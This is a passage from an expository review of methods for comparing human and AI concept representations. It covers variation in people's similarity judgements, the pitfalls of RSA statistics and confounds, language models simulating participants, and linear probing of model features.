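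Marti and colleagues grouped people with a clustering method that favours few groups and adds one only when the answers justify it. The method assumes that people in the same group differ about as much as one person's two answers to the same question. It found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. Two random people fell into the same group 14 to 70 per cent of the time for animals, and 13 to 33 per cent for politicians.

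To estimate how many groups the sample had missed, the team borrowed a formula that ecologists use to count species. In its basic form, it adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number of groups observed, where f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ the number with two. If a sample has ten groups, including four with one member and two with two, the estimate is 10 + 16/4 = 14. Many one-member groups suggest that a larger sample would contain more groups. The team concludes that at least ten to thirty versions exist even for common nouns.

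Marti and colleagues call this conservative, because more questions could only reveal more differences. But the number of groups could also be too high. Each question was shown twice in the same sitting, so people may have remembered their answers. If that made them look more consistent than they are, some of their wavering would be counted as a separate group. A second experiment makes it less likely that the groups are a quirk of the task. A thousand other people answered yes-or-no questions about whether two animals or politicians had each of 105 features, and the clustering gave 6 to 11 groups for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. Most people agreed that seals are slippery but disagreed about whether they are graceful.

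People also failed to notice the variation. On every trial, Marti and colleagues asked participants how many people out of 100 would give the same answer as they did. The guesses stayed near two thirds whenever the true figure was between 0 and about 80 per cent. Researchers who rely on their own sense of how people see a set of items could make the same error.

Groups of people who judge similarity differently may still have the same concepts. Two people may disagree about whether a penguin or a whale is more like a finch and still pick out the same birds as finches. If every such disagreement meant a different concept, most people would not share the concept of a finch, and a model could hardly be criticized for not sharing it either.

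### Measuring how shared a concept is

Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, replace the count of groups with a continuous measure. They had 125 people define nine concepts, among them *plant*, *jacket* and *chess*, in 100 to 150 characters each. A sentence encoder, a network that turns a whole sentence into one vector, gave each definition a position. The distance between the definitions of persons i and j is

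δᵢⱼ = (1 − cos(vᵢ, vⱼ))/2,

and the sharedness of a concept is 1 minus the average distance over all pairs of people.

Sharedness ranged from 0.787 for *plant* to 0.847 for *jacket*. These values look high only because scores in practice start far above zero. For example, comparing a definition of a rose with a definition of a jacket would give about 0.67. Broad concepts were the least shared in each domain, and natural kinds were no more shared than clothes or games.

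Durstewitz and Buehler also split each distance into parts,

δᵢⱼ = α + aᵢ + aⱼ + εᵢⱼ,

where α is the average and aᵢ is how much further than average person i's definition lies from everybody else's. The personal terms accounted for 65 to 73 per cent of the variance, which the paper treats as evidence of lasting individual distinctiveness. But each person defined each concept only once. A hasty or oddly worded definition is also far from everyone else's, and a single definition cannot show whether its author would write something similar next week.

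A further test suggests that the personal part is small. For each concept, participants chose which of two descriptions better fitted their own understanding, such as a tall oak or a potted orchid for *plant*. The predicted choice was the description closer to the participant's own definition. This prediction was right 63.0 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 60.6 per cent when another participant's definition was used instead. About four fifths of the advantage over guessing therefore did not depend on whose definition was used.

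This method also uses a model, the sentence encoder, to measure distances, so the encoder's geometry determines which differences in wording count. Distances from two other encoders correlated with the original ones at 0.74 to 0.84, which is reassuring, but all three encoders are of the same general type.

Durstewitz (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, a companion paper with the same main title, extends the method to a single outsider, such as a language model. The extended method compares the distances between the model's answer and each person's with the distances among the people's answers. This is a better benchmark than distance from the human average because it accounts for variation among people. Small distances need careful interpretation, though, because the average squared distance from the centre of a cloud of points to its members is about half the average squared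 distance between two members. A model that always gave the most typical answer could therefore be closer to people than they are to one another, without having an individual's variety or quirks.

### Differences between people that look like indecision

As with the split answers in the THINGS data, a pooled 60 per cent share for picture A over picture B does not show whether individuals waver or people differ from one another. SPoSE's formula uses one set of similarities for everybody, so it represents disagreement between people as indecision within a single person.

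Pooling people's judgements can create contradictions that nobody holds. Suppose people compare pictures A, B and C with a reference picture. One third of them rank the pictures A, B, C from most to least similar, one third rank them B, C, A, and one third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then rank A above B, two thirds rank B above C, and two thirds rank C above A. No set of distances from the reference picture can reproduce this cycle, although each person's ranking is consistent. This is an old example from voting theory, and *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) applies it to experiments on choice.

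Si examines simple scalability, the standard assumption that each option has a position on one scale and that the probability of choosing one option over another depends only on their positions. Under this assumption, if people choose A over B 84 per cent of the time and B over C 58 per cent of the time, they should choose A over C at least 84 per cent of the time. Data pooled across people often break this rule, which researchers have taken as a sign that some pairs are harder to compare than others. Si asks whether the pooled percentages could instead be a weighted average of the choice probabilities of people who each obey the rule.

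Differences between people cannot by themselves explain some sets of percentages. Suppose 90 per cent choose A over B, 90 per cent choose B over C, but only 60 per cent choose A over C. If each person has a fixed ranking, at most 10 per cent put B above A and at most 10 per cent put C above B, so at least 80 per cent must put A above C. The 60 per cent figure must therefore depend partly on how difficult the comparison is.

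Si applied the test to existing data on snack choices and on judgements of image similarity. In both, differences between people accounted well for the departures from simple scalability. This explanation fitted more of the real data than comparison difficulty did and ruled out more randomly generated data, so its better fit does not come from being more permissive. Pooled data can only be compatible with participants having stable, differing perceptions. Confirming that they do requires repeated choices from the same individuals.

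### Who resembles whom

A model meant to describe individuals should also reproduce the differences among them. Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments*, tested this with eight people whose brains had been scanned while they looked at thousands of photographs. Each person also spent 45 minutes arranging the same 100 photographs in a circle by similarity. The team had a brain-encoding model for each person, which is a network trained to predict that person's brain responses to new pictures.

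The geometry of the predicted brain responses correlated with the person's own judgements at 0.198 on average, compared with 0.146 for the measured responses. The correlation was higher for the predicted responses in all eight people. Chong and colleagues favour the explanation that the encoder learned from about 9,000 pictures and its output contains less measurement noise than a scan does.

They then asked whether people with similar judgements also had similar brain geometries. For each of the 28 pairs among the eight people, the team correlated the two people's judgement matrices and, separately, their encoders' matrices. They then correlated the two lists of 28 numbers. The result was −0.028, or −0.193 with measured brain responses in place of the encoders, and neither was distinguishable from zero. The encoders captured individual differences in measured brain activity, with a correlation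 of 0.819, but not individual differences in judgement.

| Model of each person | Correlation with the person's own judgements | Match to who resembles whom in judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder as first trained | 0.192 | −0.026 |
| Encoder adjusted to a general similarity model | 0.287 | −0.099 |
| Encoder adjusted to a personal similarity model | 0.377 | 0.508 |

(The values for the original encoder differ slightly from those above because this comparison averaged over repeated splits of the images.) The general similarity model was DreamSim, which had been trained on many people's judgements. Adjusting the encoders to match DreamSim raised their average correlation with individual people's judgements, but did not help them capture how the eight people differed. The average can rise solely because the encoders better capture what people have in common. Only a version of DreamSim fitted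 to each person's own arrangement recovered the differences.

Eight people give only 28 pairs, and each person arranged the pictures only once, so the near-zero results do not rule out a moderate relationship. The contrast between the general and the personal adjustment is more informative, because Chong and colleagues started both from the same encoders and used the same procedure.

### Pairs that share items

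The 100 photographs in that study make 4,950 pairs, but the pairs are not independent observations. Each photograph appears in 99 pairs, so if a model misplaces one photograph, 99 distances change together. A significance test that treats the pairs as independent is therefore too lenient, and a correlation of only 0.03 would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold.

In the most extreme case, each distance is the sum of two numbers, one for how unusual each picture in the pair is. The correlation between two such distance matrices equals the correlation between the two lists of 100 numbers behind them, and chance alone will often produce correlations up to about 0.20. Real matrices are less extreme, but the additive part can still be large. It made up about two thirds of the variance in the definitions that Durstewitz and Buehler collected, where the distances were between people.

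To test whether two matrices are related at all, researchers shuffle the item labels in one of them, recompute the correlation, and repeat this thousands of times. Rows and columns move together, so a photograph moved from position 12 to position 57 keeps its distances to all the other photographs. If only 1 per cent of the shuffled matrices correlate as strongly as the original, chance is an unlikely explanation. Shuffling the 4,950 cells individually would destroy the dependence between pairs and make chance correlations look smaller than they are. Chong and colleagues shuffled the labels of people in the same way when they compared the 28 pairs.

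To estimate how much the score would change with other pictures, which shuffling does not measure, researchers use the bootstrap. It treats the items as a stand-in for the population they came from. Researchers draw 100 items with replacement from the original 100, so some appear more than once and roughly 37 don't appear at all. They compute the correlation for this new set, repeat the process, and use the spread of the results to estimate the uncertainty due to the choice of items. They have to leave out pairs made of an item and its own copy, because these have zero distance in both systems and would raise the correlation.

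The bootstrap can only extend a result to items that could have been picked in the same way. If all the pictures show animals or vehicles, resampling them can't show whether the result holds for tools.

### Treating people and items both as samples

A common way to compare two models is to compute the difference between their scores for each person and run a t-test across people. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, show that this can produce many false positives. They simulated two models that were equally good over a pool of 1,000 items, then ran simulated experiments on a smaller sample of the items. A valid test should find a difference in no more than 5 per cent of experiments. Tests that treated only people as a sample wrongly found a difference more often as the number of people grew, up to 60 per cent of the time with 40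 people.

Adding people made things worse because one model happens to do better on any particular set of items. With more people, researchers become more certain which model is better on those items, and they then report that result as if it held for items in general.

The obvious remedy is to resample people and items at the same time, but it overshoots. Schütt and colleagues divide the variance of a result into a part due to the choice of people, a part due to the choice of items, and noise that belongs to particular combinations of the two. Resampling people also picks up noise, and so does resampling items. Doing both together counts the noise three times. They cancel the surplus with

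corrected variance = 2 × (variance from people + variance from items) − variance from both,

where each term on the right comes from its own bootstrap.

Suppose the true variance of the difference between two models' scores is made up of 0.0001 from people, 0.0004 from items and 0.0002 from noise.

| What the researcher resamples | Estimated variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.017 |
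| Items only | 4 + 2 = 6 | 0.024 |
| Both, uncorrected | 1 + 4 + 3 × 2 = 11 | 0.033 |
| Both, corrected | 2 × (3 + 6) − 11 = 7 | 0.026 |

If one resampled only people, a difference of 0.05 between the models would be 2.9 standard errors, which most readers would accept as firm evidence. The same difference is 1.9 standard errors with the corrected estimate, just short of the usual threshold, and 1.5 without the correction.

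Because the subtraction can go wrong in small samples, Schütt and colleagues keep the corrected variance between the larger of the two single estimates and the uncorrected one. They tested the method on artificial brain data generated from one layer of AlexNet, with new images and new simulated people each time, and compared the estimated uncertainty with the true spread over repeated experiments. The estimates were accurate with at least about 20 people and 40 items. In these simulations the items contributed more variance than the people, so adding items helped more than adding people, though other data could reverse this.

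### What changes when a model runs again

A network with fixed weights gives the same geometry every time it runs on the same input, so repeated runs add no information. Schiekiera et al. and Bollepally et al. found that changing the prompt or the surrounding text can change the activations and the answers. Written answers also vary if the program draws each token at random from the model's probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. The softmax temperature controls how random that draw is. Retraining the same design from another random seed produces a different network.

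Some researchers simulate many participants with one language model by varying the prompt and sampling its responses. Ogg and Wolmetz (2024), in *Measuring Alignment between Human and Artificial Intelligence with Representational Similarity Analysis*, asked GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs drawn from 67 words. They created 24 simulated participants for each text model by combining eight surnames with "Ms.", "Mr." and "Dr.", and set the temperature to 1.0 to encourage variety. The human ratings came from an earlier study.

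GPT-4's average ratings correlated with the human average at 0.70, against 0.46 for GPT-3.5. But GPT-4's simulated participants were more alike than the real ones. No model matched both the typical agreement between two people and the range of that agreement. *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Ogg, Bose and colleagues, 2024) added GPT-4o, a smaller version of it and eight small open models. GPT-4o came closest to people, but again no model captured the variation between individuals, and none agreed more than moderately with any single person. How human-like the models were also depended on the prompts and settings.

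These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the finding may not hold for current ones. The human sample is also small, as eight participants form only 28 pairs. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from a model that has learned something near the average of what many people write, like the model that weighted kind and colour equally.

Even if a model's answers varied as much as people's do, the simulated participants might not have distinct points of view. Raising the temperature makes runs disagree by adding random error to each answer, whereas people who disagree with one another mostly give consistent answers when asked again. Testing whether a simulated "Dr. Nguyen" has a point of view would require running the same prompt several times and checking whether its answers resemble each other more than they resemble those of a simulated "Ms. Olson".

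Context can produce large variation even without randomness. In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a language model start from opposite positions and argue for ten rounds over a choice between two options. As an internal measure of agreement, they trained a linear classifier to recognise, from a model's activations at the moment of decision, whether it agreed with its partner. The models always took the most likely token, so differences could come only from the text in their context. The study measured agreement between the two copies, not between a model and people, but it shows how unsteady a single reading of a model's activations can be.

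Simhi and colleagues tested three open models on five sets of scenarios. They scored how differently the internal measure developed across conversations, and the scores were 0.90 to 0.99, where 1 means the conversations had nothing in common. Within a conversation, the measure reversed direction at 54 to 71 per cent of turns. A series of unrelated random numbers reverses about two thirds of the time, so single conversations showed hardly any trend. The models' stated decisions seldom changed. The internal measure rose smoothly only when the team averaged it over many conversations, and this average rose along with the share of conversations in which the copies agreed.

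Some of the fluctuation may be classifier error, since the classifier was trained only on turns before the first change of mind, but other classifiers gave similarly variable results. Whatever the cause, a researcher who read the activations in only one conversation could have reported almost any value. The average over conversations is stable but may not describe any single conversation.

There is much less evidence here about training seeds. Ogg and colleagues, for example, compared their language models with two published versions of AlexNet, using one seed of each. That is enough for a claim about those two networks, but a claim about a design or a training method, such as the advantage of training on a few broad classes, requires several networks trained in the same way.

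### What to state, and for whom a result holds

Repeating a measurement across one factor, such as people, supports generalising across that factor only. *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2021), the preprint on the statistical method, explains this for repeated measurements, people and items. The same reasoning applies to models.

| What varies | What to state | What repeating it allows one to generalise to |
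|---|---|---|
| Sessions | Number per person, time between them, whether averaged | New measurements of the same people and items |
| People | Number, recruitment, spread of individual scores | Other people recruited in the same way |
| Items | Number, how chosen, whether resampled | Other items chosen in the same way |
| Prompts and contexts | Exact wording, number of versions | Other wordings of the same type |
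| Sampled answers | Temperature, number of runs | More answers from the same model to the same prompt |
| Training seeds | Number of networks trained | Other networks trained in the same way |

The comparison of 0.198 with 0.146 is based on 100 photographs and eight people, with one arrangement and one encoder per person. Its p-value of 0.008 is the smallest that a two-sided test can give with eight people. Only the people are treated as a sample, so the result is evidence about how other people would judge these 100 photographs. Testing whether encoders would also beat measured brain responses on another 100 photographs would require resampling the items. Likewise, the 24 simulated participants are 24 runs of one set of weights. Simulating more participants by adding names would describe GPT-4 more precisely, but the sample would still contain only one model.

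## How different features can produce the same correlation

A model can closely match human similarity judgements even if it can barely tell the items apart. In the earlier example, a model that can only tell animals from vehicles would give a similarity of 1 to the dog and cat, 1 to the van and bus, and 0 to any pair of an animal and a vehicle.

| Pair | Human similarity | Category-only model | Human rank | Model rank |
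|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog–cat | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Van–bus | 0.80 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Dog–van | 0.20 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Dog–bus | 0.15 | 0 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Cat–van | 0.10 | 0 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Cat–bus | 0.05 | 0 | 6 | 4.5 |

Tied pairs share the average of the ranks they occupy. The category-only model has a Spearman coefficient of 0.83, only slightly below the 0.89 of the earlier model, which had a separate value for every pair. Its Pearson coefficient is higher than the earlier model's, at 0.99 compared with 0.96.

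Adding items does not remove the problem. Suppose people judge every pair within a category to be more alike than every mixed pair, and let p be the share of pairs that fall within a category. The category-only model then has a Spearman coefficient of about

√[3p(1 − p)].

With 50 animals and 50 vehicles, the share of pairs that fall within a category, p, is 0.495, and a category-only model reaches a coefficient of 0.87. A model could even reverse the human order among the within-category pairs, and again among the mixed pairs, and still score about 0.50. With ten unrelated categories of ten items each, p falls to 0.09 and the category-only model reaches only 0.50. But real categories are usually related. Dogs and birds are both animals, for example, and getting such broad groups right also raises a model's score.

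### Second-order confounds

The category-only model uses a distinction that people also use, but a model can score well even with a feature that people ignore. If the animals in a set of photographs stand on grass and the vehicles are on roads, a model that responds only to the background will produce much the same matrix as one that responds to the kind of object.

Background is then a confound, a feature that accompanies the one of interest and can be mistaken for it. For background to produce a misleading correlation in RSA over many categories, it must predict each item's category, and items that differ more in kind must also tend to differ more in background. A feature that meets this second condition is a second-order confound.

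*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) describes two hypothetical systems, one that represents only how surfaces reflect light and another that represents only overall shape. Balloons resemble light bulbs in both reflectance and shape, while dogs differ from light bulbs in both. For a set of items like these, the two systems have similar geometries even though they share no features. A dissimilarity matrix records how far apart items are but not which features separate them, so correlating the two systems' matrices cannot reveal that they represent different features.

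### Two functions that agree on one dataset

Dujmović and colleagues began with a case in which they knew exactly what each system computed. Every object was a point x on a plane, and the two systems measured the similarity of points x and y as

exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²) and (x · y)/(‖x‖ ‖y‖).

The expression on the left depends on the straight-line distance between the points, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls as that distance grows. The expression on the right is cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between the points as seen from the origin.

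One dataset had 50 points scattered around (1, 8) and 50 around (8, 1). These centres are 9.9 apart and lie in very different directions from the origin, with a cosine of 0.25. The distance-based and angle-based systems therefore both separated the clusters, and their matrices correlated strongly. The other dataset had clusters around (1, 1) and (8, 8). These centres are also 9.9 apart, but they lie in the same direction, with a cosine of 1. The distance-based system still separated the clusters, but the angle-based system did not, and the correlation was low.

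Dujmović and colleagues call the strong correlation between different functions a mimic effect, and the change in correlation from one dataset to another a modulation effect. Neither function changed between the datasets, so a score from one dataset alone would have been a poor measure of how similar the functions were.

### A network that classifies by one pixel

Dujmović and colleagues repeated the demonstration with image classifiers, because two formulas on a plane are far simpler than a vision model. They trained a standard network, VGG-16, on small photographs in ten categories, such as aeroplanes, ships, cats and dogs, and calculated how far apart it placed each pair of categories. A search program then found ten positions in the image, one per category, so that the distances between positions correlated above 0.90 with the network's distances between categories. For example, if the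 network placed cats close to dogs and far from ships, the cat position was close to the dog position and far from the ship position.

The team added one pixel to every photograph, in a position that indicated the photograph's category, and trained a second network on the altered photographs. This network classified them perfectly, but did little better than chance without the pixel. The normal network was equally accurate with and without the pixel, so the two networks were clearly using different features.

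On pictures that contained the pixel, their RSA score was still about as high as the score between two normally trained networks. The score was much lower when the team chose positions whose distances were unrelated or inversely related to the normal network's. It was also low on pictures without the pixel.

Both networks started from the same version of VGG-16, trained on ImageNet, and might have kept some of its features, but that would not explain why moving the pixels lowered the score. The choice of test pictures may have helped produce the correlation. The team used the five pictures per category whose activations were closest to the category's average, which makes category structure more prominent than in a random sample.

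### Comparisons with monkey and human brains

To compare networks with a brain, Dujmović and colleagues used existing recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques that had seen 3,200 pictures in eight categories. This area is a late stage of visual processing and is important for recognising objects. The team added a white patch of five by five pixels to each picture and trained networks from scratch on the altered pictures. They chose the patch positions to match the distances between categories in the monkeys' recordings.

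A network that relied entirely on the patch matched the monkeys' geometry as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did. The monkeys had never seen the patches, so their neurons could not have been responding to them. The network and the monkeys therefore certainly used different features, but the case is artificial because they saw different pictures. The match was possible because a search had placed the patches so that their positions reproduced the monkeys' geometry. The main analysis compared only eight categories, which give 28 distances, although the results were similar with all 3,200 pictures.

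The remaining study used 92 pictures from the well-known comparison of human and monkey brains, in six groups: human faces, human bodies, animal faces, animal bodies, natural objects and artificial objects. Instead of using a search, the team placed the pixels by hand, following only the hierarchy of the groups. Pixels for living things were closer to one another than to those for objects, and pixels for faces were closer to one another than to those for bodies.

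Networks that relied on the pixel matched the human brain data as well as a normally trained network did, on average across five such arrangements. Networks scored significantly lower when the pixel's positions were random. A feature therefore only has to follow the category hierarchy to produce a typical score, and needs no special tuning to the brain data. Colour, texture and outline may well follow that hierarchy in natural photographs.

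Dujmović and colleagues conclude that mistaken inferences from high RSA scores are probable, but they acknowledge that their studies cannot show whether confounds explain any published result. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* argues that such confounds "likely exist" in datasets that researchers have used. The hierarchy study makes this plausible, but confirming it would require identifying a confound in real pictures and showing that the score falls when it is removed.

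### How much of the agreement one property explains

Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025) did something similar with words in *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*. The property was concreteness, which is how much a word refers to something people can perceive. It is high for "table" and low for "justice". Forty German speakers judged all 9,880 possible triplets of 40 nouns, each triplet once, and then rated the nouns for concreteness. The team compared the similarities from the triplet judgements with word vectors from five language models. The correlations ranged from 0.14 for a German GPT-2 to 0.53 for word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector.

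The team then ran an ablation, removing concreteness from the vectors to measure how much the correlations would fall. They fitted a regression on other words to predict a word's vector from its concreteness, subtracted the predicted part from the vectors of the 40 nouns, and recalculated the correlations. The correlations fell by 20.6 per cent on average and by 26 per cent for word2vec. Removing word frequency, word length or spelling similarity lowered them by less than 7.6 per cent.

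Concreteness contributed more to the alignment than any other property Iaia and colleagues tested, but about four fifths of the correlation remained after they removed it by regression. Their description of the alignment as "critically driven" by concreteness is therefore too strong. The one-fifth drop also partly reflects their choice of words, because they picked from the group of related nouns that varied most in concreteness and deliberately included eight very concrete and eight very abstract ones. However, the regression may have missed some of the influence of concreteness, because it removes only linear effects.

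It is also hard to say which property the team removed, because concreteness in these nouns correlated at 0.93 with how easily people can picture what the word means. Removing ease of picturing instead also reduced the correlation significantly in four of the five models, though by less.

### Very coarse training

The vision networks that Mehta and Bonner trained on a few broad classes raise a similar question about the THINGS similarities. To make the classes, they took the image vectors of an existing network, found the direction in which the vectors varied most, and split the pictures into two halves along it. They repeated the split along further directions, so three directions gave eight classes. Each class in the CLIP-based version held between about 94,000 and 221,000 pictures. The labels therefore contained very little information about any one picture, yet training on them was enough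 to produce the close match with people.

When Mehta and Bonner based the coarse classes on raw pixel values, the trained networks matched brain data less well than an untrained network. They also made eight classes by hand, without using an existing AI model, from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small enough to hold or not, and indoor or outdoor. A network trained on these classes matched human similarity judgements better than one trained on the usual 1,000 classes, though slightly less well than the CLIP-based network.

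Perhaps people's sense of similarity rests mainly on broad kinds, and the coarse networks capture this. The score may also give too much weight to broad kinds, because random triplets seldom test distinctions between similar objects. Mehta and Bonner found that the eight-class network did better for 82 per cent of objects and in all ten of the broad categories they examined. This doesn't rule out the second explanation, because they scored each object by its distances to all the others. For a living thing, only 204 of the 1,853 distances are to other living things. A network could therefore improve on all ten categories by separating them more sharply, without ordering the members of any category as people do.

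Networks trained on eight labels can still give different vectors to pictures in the same class, so they are not category-only models. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that recognising specific objects must require learning beyond a few broad distinctions. We therefore do not know how much of the human order within categories their networks reproduce, and we cannot infer it from the overall correlation.

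### Networks that do the same thing but look different

The opposite error is also possible. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two facts about a string of 32 zeros and ones: the value of one particular digit, which was easy, and whether four other digits added up to an odd number, which was hard. The networks learned to report both perfectly on new strings.

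In the layer just before the output, the easy fact accounted for over half of the variance in the activations and the hard one for only about 5 per cent. Since variance grows with the square of distance, two strings that differ only in the easy fact are about √10, or 3.2, times as far apart as two that differ only in the hard one. The easy fact therefore dominates the dissimilarity matrix, even though the network's output depends equally on both.

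The hard fact still affected the network's output. When the researchers shifted the activations along the direction associated with that fact, the network's answers about it flipped, while its answers about the easy fact stayed the same.

Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on different pairs of facts and compared them with RSA. Two networks that computed whether the same digits summed to an odd or even number could be less similar to each other than either was to a network that only read off single digits. Part of the reason is that networks learn easy features first, and features learned first account for more of the variance. Hard features can also be computed in several ways. To check that exactly one of two digits is 1, a network can test for "at least one" and rule out "both", or it can test for each of the two acceptable combinations separately. Both methods give the same answer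 through different intermediate activations.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Representation biases* that when a noise ceiling is based on agreement between individuals, some of what it counts as noise could be important computation that each individual carries out differently. Networks trained on several hard features matched one another less well than they matched networks trained on several easy features, although the easy-feature networks could not do the hard tasks. If the hard-feature networks were participants in an experiment, a model without their main ability would look more typical of the group than a fellow participant would.

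These results come from small networks on artificial tasks, and the bias does not always favour the easier feature. In one experiment with pictures of single objects, a common type of vision network gave more variance to shape than to colour, although colour was easier to learn, so no fixed rule can correct for the bias. Even so, the results make a low correlation with human judgements weak evidence that a model lacks a feature, because the model may use the feature even if it contributes little to the distances.

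### The same geometry from differently organised units

In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) kept the geometry nearly constant but changed how the units produced it. They trained 20 ordinary networks to recognise handwritten digits, and 20 others with an additional goal that pushed units to respond alike if they responded most strongly to the same digit. In the ordinary networks, a typical unit responded to several digits to varying degrees. In the other 20, the units formed distinct, specialised groups. Both kinds of network recognised about 98.5 per cent of digits.

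To measure the difference, the team treated each unit as a point positioned by its responses to the pictures. They then compared the shapes of the resulting clouds of points, using a measure that equals 1 for identical shapes. The scores in the table are relative to the ordinary networks.

| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialist units |
|---|---|---|
| RSA score | 0.958 | 0.961 |
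| Similarity of unit organisation | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

Unsurprisingly, RSA did not detect the reorganisation, because it is designed to ignore which unit does what. The result for blurred digits matters more because it concerns behaviour. Two groups of networks with the same geometry on clear digits behaved differently on pictures outside the tested set. But the gap is only 3.6 percentage points, and both groups did badly.

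The organisation of units may not matter to whether two systems share concepts. If they sort the same things, recognise the same new cases and draw the same inferences, most people would say they share a concept, even if one has more specialised units. Bertram and colleagues are concerned with mechanism, and they say their results "do not invalidate" measures such as RSA but limit the conclusions those measures support.

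### What the geometry does guarantee

RSA's defenders can point to a mathematical result about what one can read from a representation. A linear readout multiplies each unit's activation by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. Many parts of brains and networks work roughly like this. Suppose one system's vectors are a rotated version of another's, so that every x becomes Qx, where Q is the rotation. Rotating the weights w in the same way gives

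(Qw) · (Qx) = w · x.

Because the totals are identical, a linear readout can divide the items in the same ways in both systems. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, explain that the geometry captures all the information available to such readouts, even though different sets of neurons can produce the same geometry. On this view, it is an advantage that RSA ignores individual units, because it compares the information that the rest of the system could use.

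But the guarantee holds only if the distances are equal, and a high correlation does not make them equal. The category-only model correlates with human judgements at 0.83, or 0.87 with a hundred items, yet if it gives the dog and the cat the same vector, no readout can tell them apart. The guarantee also covers only the tested items and the information a readout could extract from them, which may differ from what the system uses.

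Many researchers claim only that the geometries are similar. Dujmović and colleagues say that they are not condemning RSA itself, and that careful authors use "similar representations" as shorthand for similar geometries. They think RSA is useful for testing explicit hypotheses, for example by comparing brain data with a matrix built from the brightness of each picture.

The planted confounds may also be less common in natural data than the experiments suggest. Most positions for the pixel or patch did not produce a high score, and the researchers had to choose them with a search or a hierarchy. A natural feature unrelated to how people see objects would be unlikely to match human distances over a large and varied set of them. A match would not be surprising with a few broad categories, such as animals and vehicles, because many features differ together between them.

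### Controls and what they miss

When researchers suspect a particular property, they can calculate a partial correlation, which estimates how strongly two matrices would correlate if the property were held constant. With H for the human matrix, M for the model's and C for the matrix of the suspected property, it is

r(HM without C) = [r(HM) − r(HC) r(MC)] / √{[1 − r(HC)²][1 − r(MC)²]}.

In the four-item example, the detailed model correlates with people at 0.886, and both correlate with the category-only matrix at 0.828. The partial correlation controlling for that matrix is 0.64, so the model also captures some of the human order among pairs of the same type, though six pairs are far too few for a real conclusion. The published figures for the German nouns allow a similar rough estimate. The vectors from fastText, another of the five models, correlated with people at 0.51 and with rated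 concreteness at 0.30, and people's similarities correlated with concreteness at about 0.53. Controlling for concreteness gives a partial correlation of 0.43, which is consistent with the ablation result that most of the match has another source.

Partial correlation controls only for properties that someone has measured. If a property is measured noisily, some of its influence remains. The method can also remove too much. People sort things into animals and vehicles, so if a model does the same for the same reasons, controlling for category removes a real similarity along with any spurious one.

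Researchers can also calculate the correlation within each category separately. Fifty animals give 1,225 pairs, and a model that represents only category cannot rank them by similarity. This test is stricter than Mehta and Bonner's scores for individual objects, but the same problem can recur with subcategories, since a model might separate only birds from mammals. Similarities also vary less within a category, so noise has a larger effect. Each category therefore needs its own noise ceiling, because a low score may reflect unreliable human data.

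Testing on new items helps reveal a confound only if the new items don't share it. If animals also stand on grass in the new photographs, a model that uses the background will do just as well on them. For this reason, Dujmović and colleagues regard cross-validation (fitting on one part of the data and testing on another) as insufficient, and they know of no statistical method that completely removes unknown confounds. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) finds that a correction published in 2022 does not eliminate a confound that arises from symmetries among the stimuli.

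A better approach is to choose items for which the possible features disagree. A glossy china dog has the shape of a dog but reflects light more like a light bulb, so a system that uses shape and one that uses reflectance will place it differently. The modulation effect then serves as a test, because if the score drops sharply on such items, the earlier agreement depended on the set. Researchers can also alter one feature at a time, for example by putting the animals on roads. In the pixel experiment, removing the pixel was enough to expose the difference between the networks, but the team knew which pixel to remove. A natural photograph has far more features that could be responsible than an experiment can vary.

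## What happens when the model is first fitted to human choices

A model layer may respond to the same features as people but weight them differently, in which case a low score from raw similarities understates what the layer contains. Many researchers therefore use some of the human choices to reweight the features, then score the model on the remaining choices. This nearly always raises the score, but part of the agreement then comes from the human data rather than the model.

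### Fitting a matrix to the choices

Linear probing replaces each item's vector x with Wx, where W is a table of numbers that stays the same for every item. The similarity of items i and j becomes

sᵢⱼ = (Wxᵢ) · (Wxⱼ).

Suppose a layer has two units. The first gives 1 for animals and −1 for vehicles, and the second gives 2 for black things and −2 for white ones. A black dog is then (1, 2), a white cat is (1, −2) and a black van is (−1, 2). The dot products are 3 for dog and van, −3 for dog and cat, and −5 for cat and van, so the cat is the odd one out. Now suppose W doubles the first number and halves the second, which adds no information about animals or colours. The dog becomes (2, 1), the cat (2, −1) and the van (−2, 1). The dot product is now 3 for dog and cat and −3 for dog and van, so the van is the odd one out, as it would be for most people.

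This W has one weight per unit. A full W can also mix units, for example by adding half of one to another. Researchers look for the W that minimises

−(1/N) Σ log P(the person's choice) + λ‖W − γI‖²,

where the sum runs over N trials and P comes from the softmax rule. The first part is small when the model gives high probabilities to the choices people made. The second is a penalty. I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged, γ is the average of the numbers on W's diagonal, and the double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared entries. A large λ keeps the fitted geometry close to the original one. Avitan and Golan chose this penalty because the usual one pulls W towards zero, which makes all the similarities equal and reduces the model to guessing.

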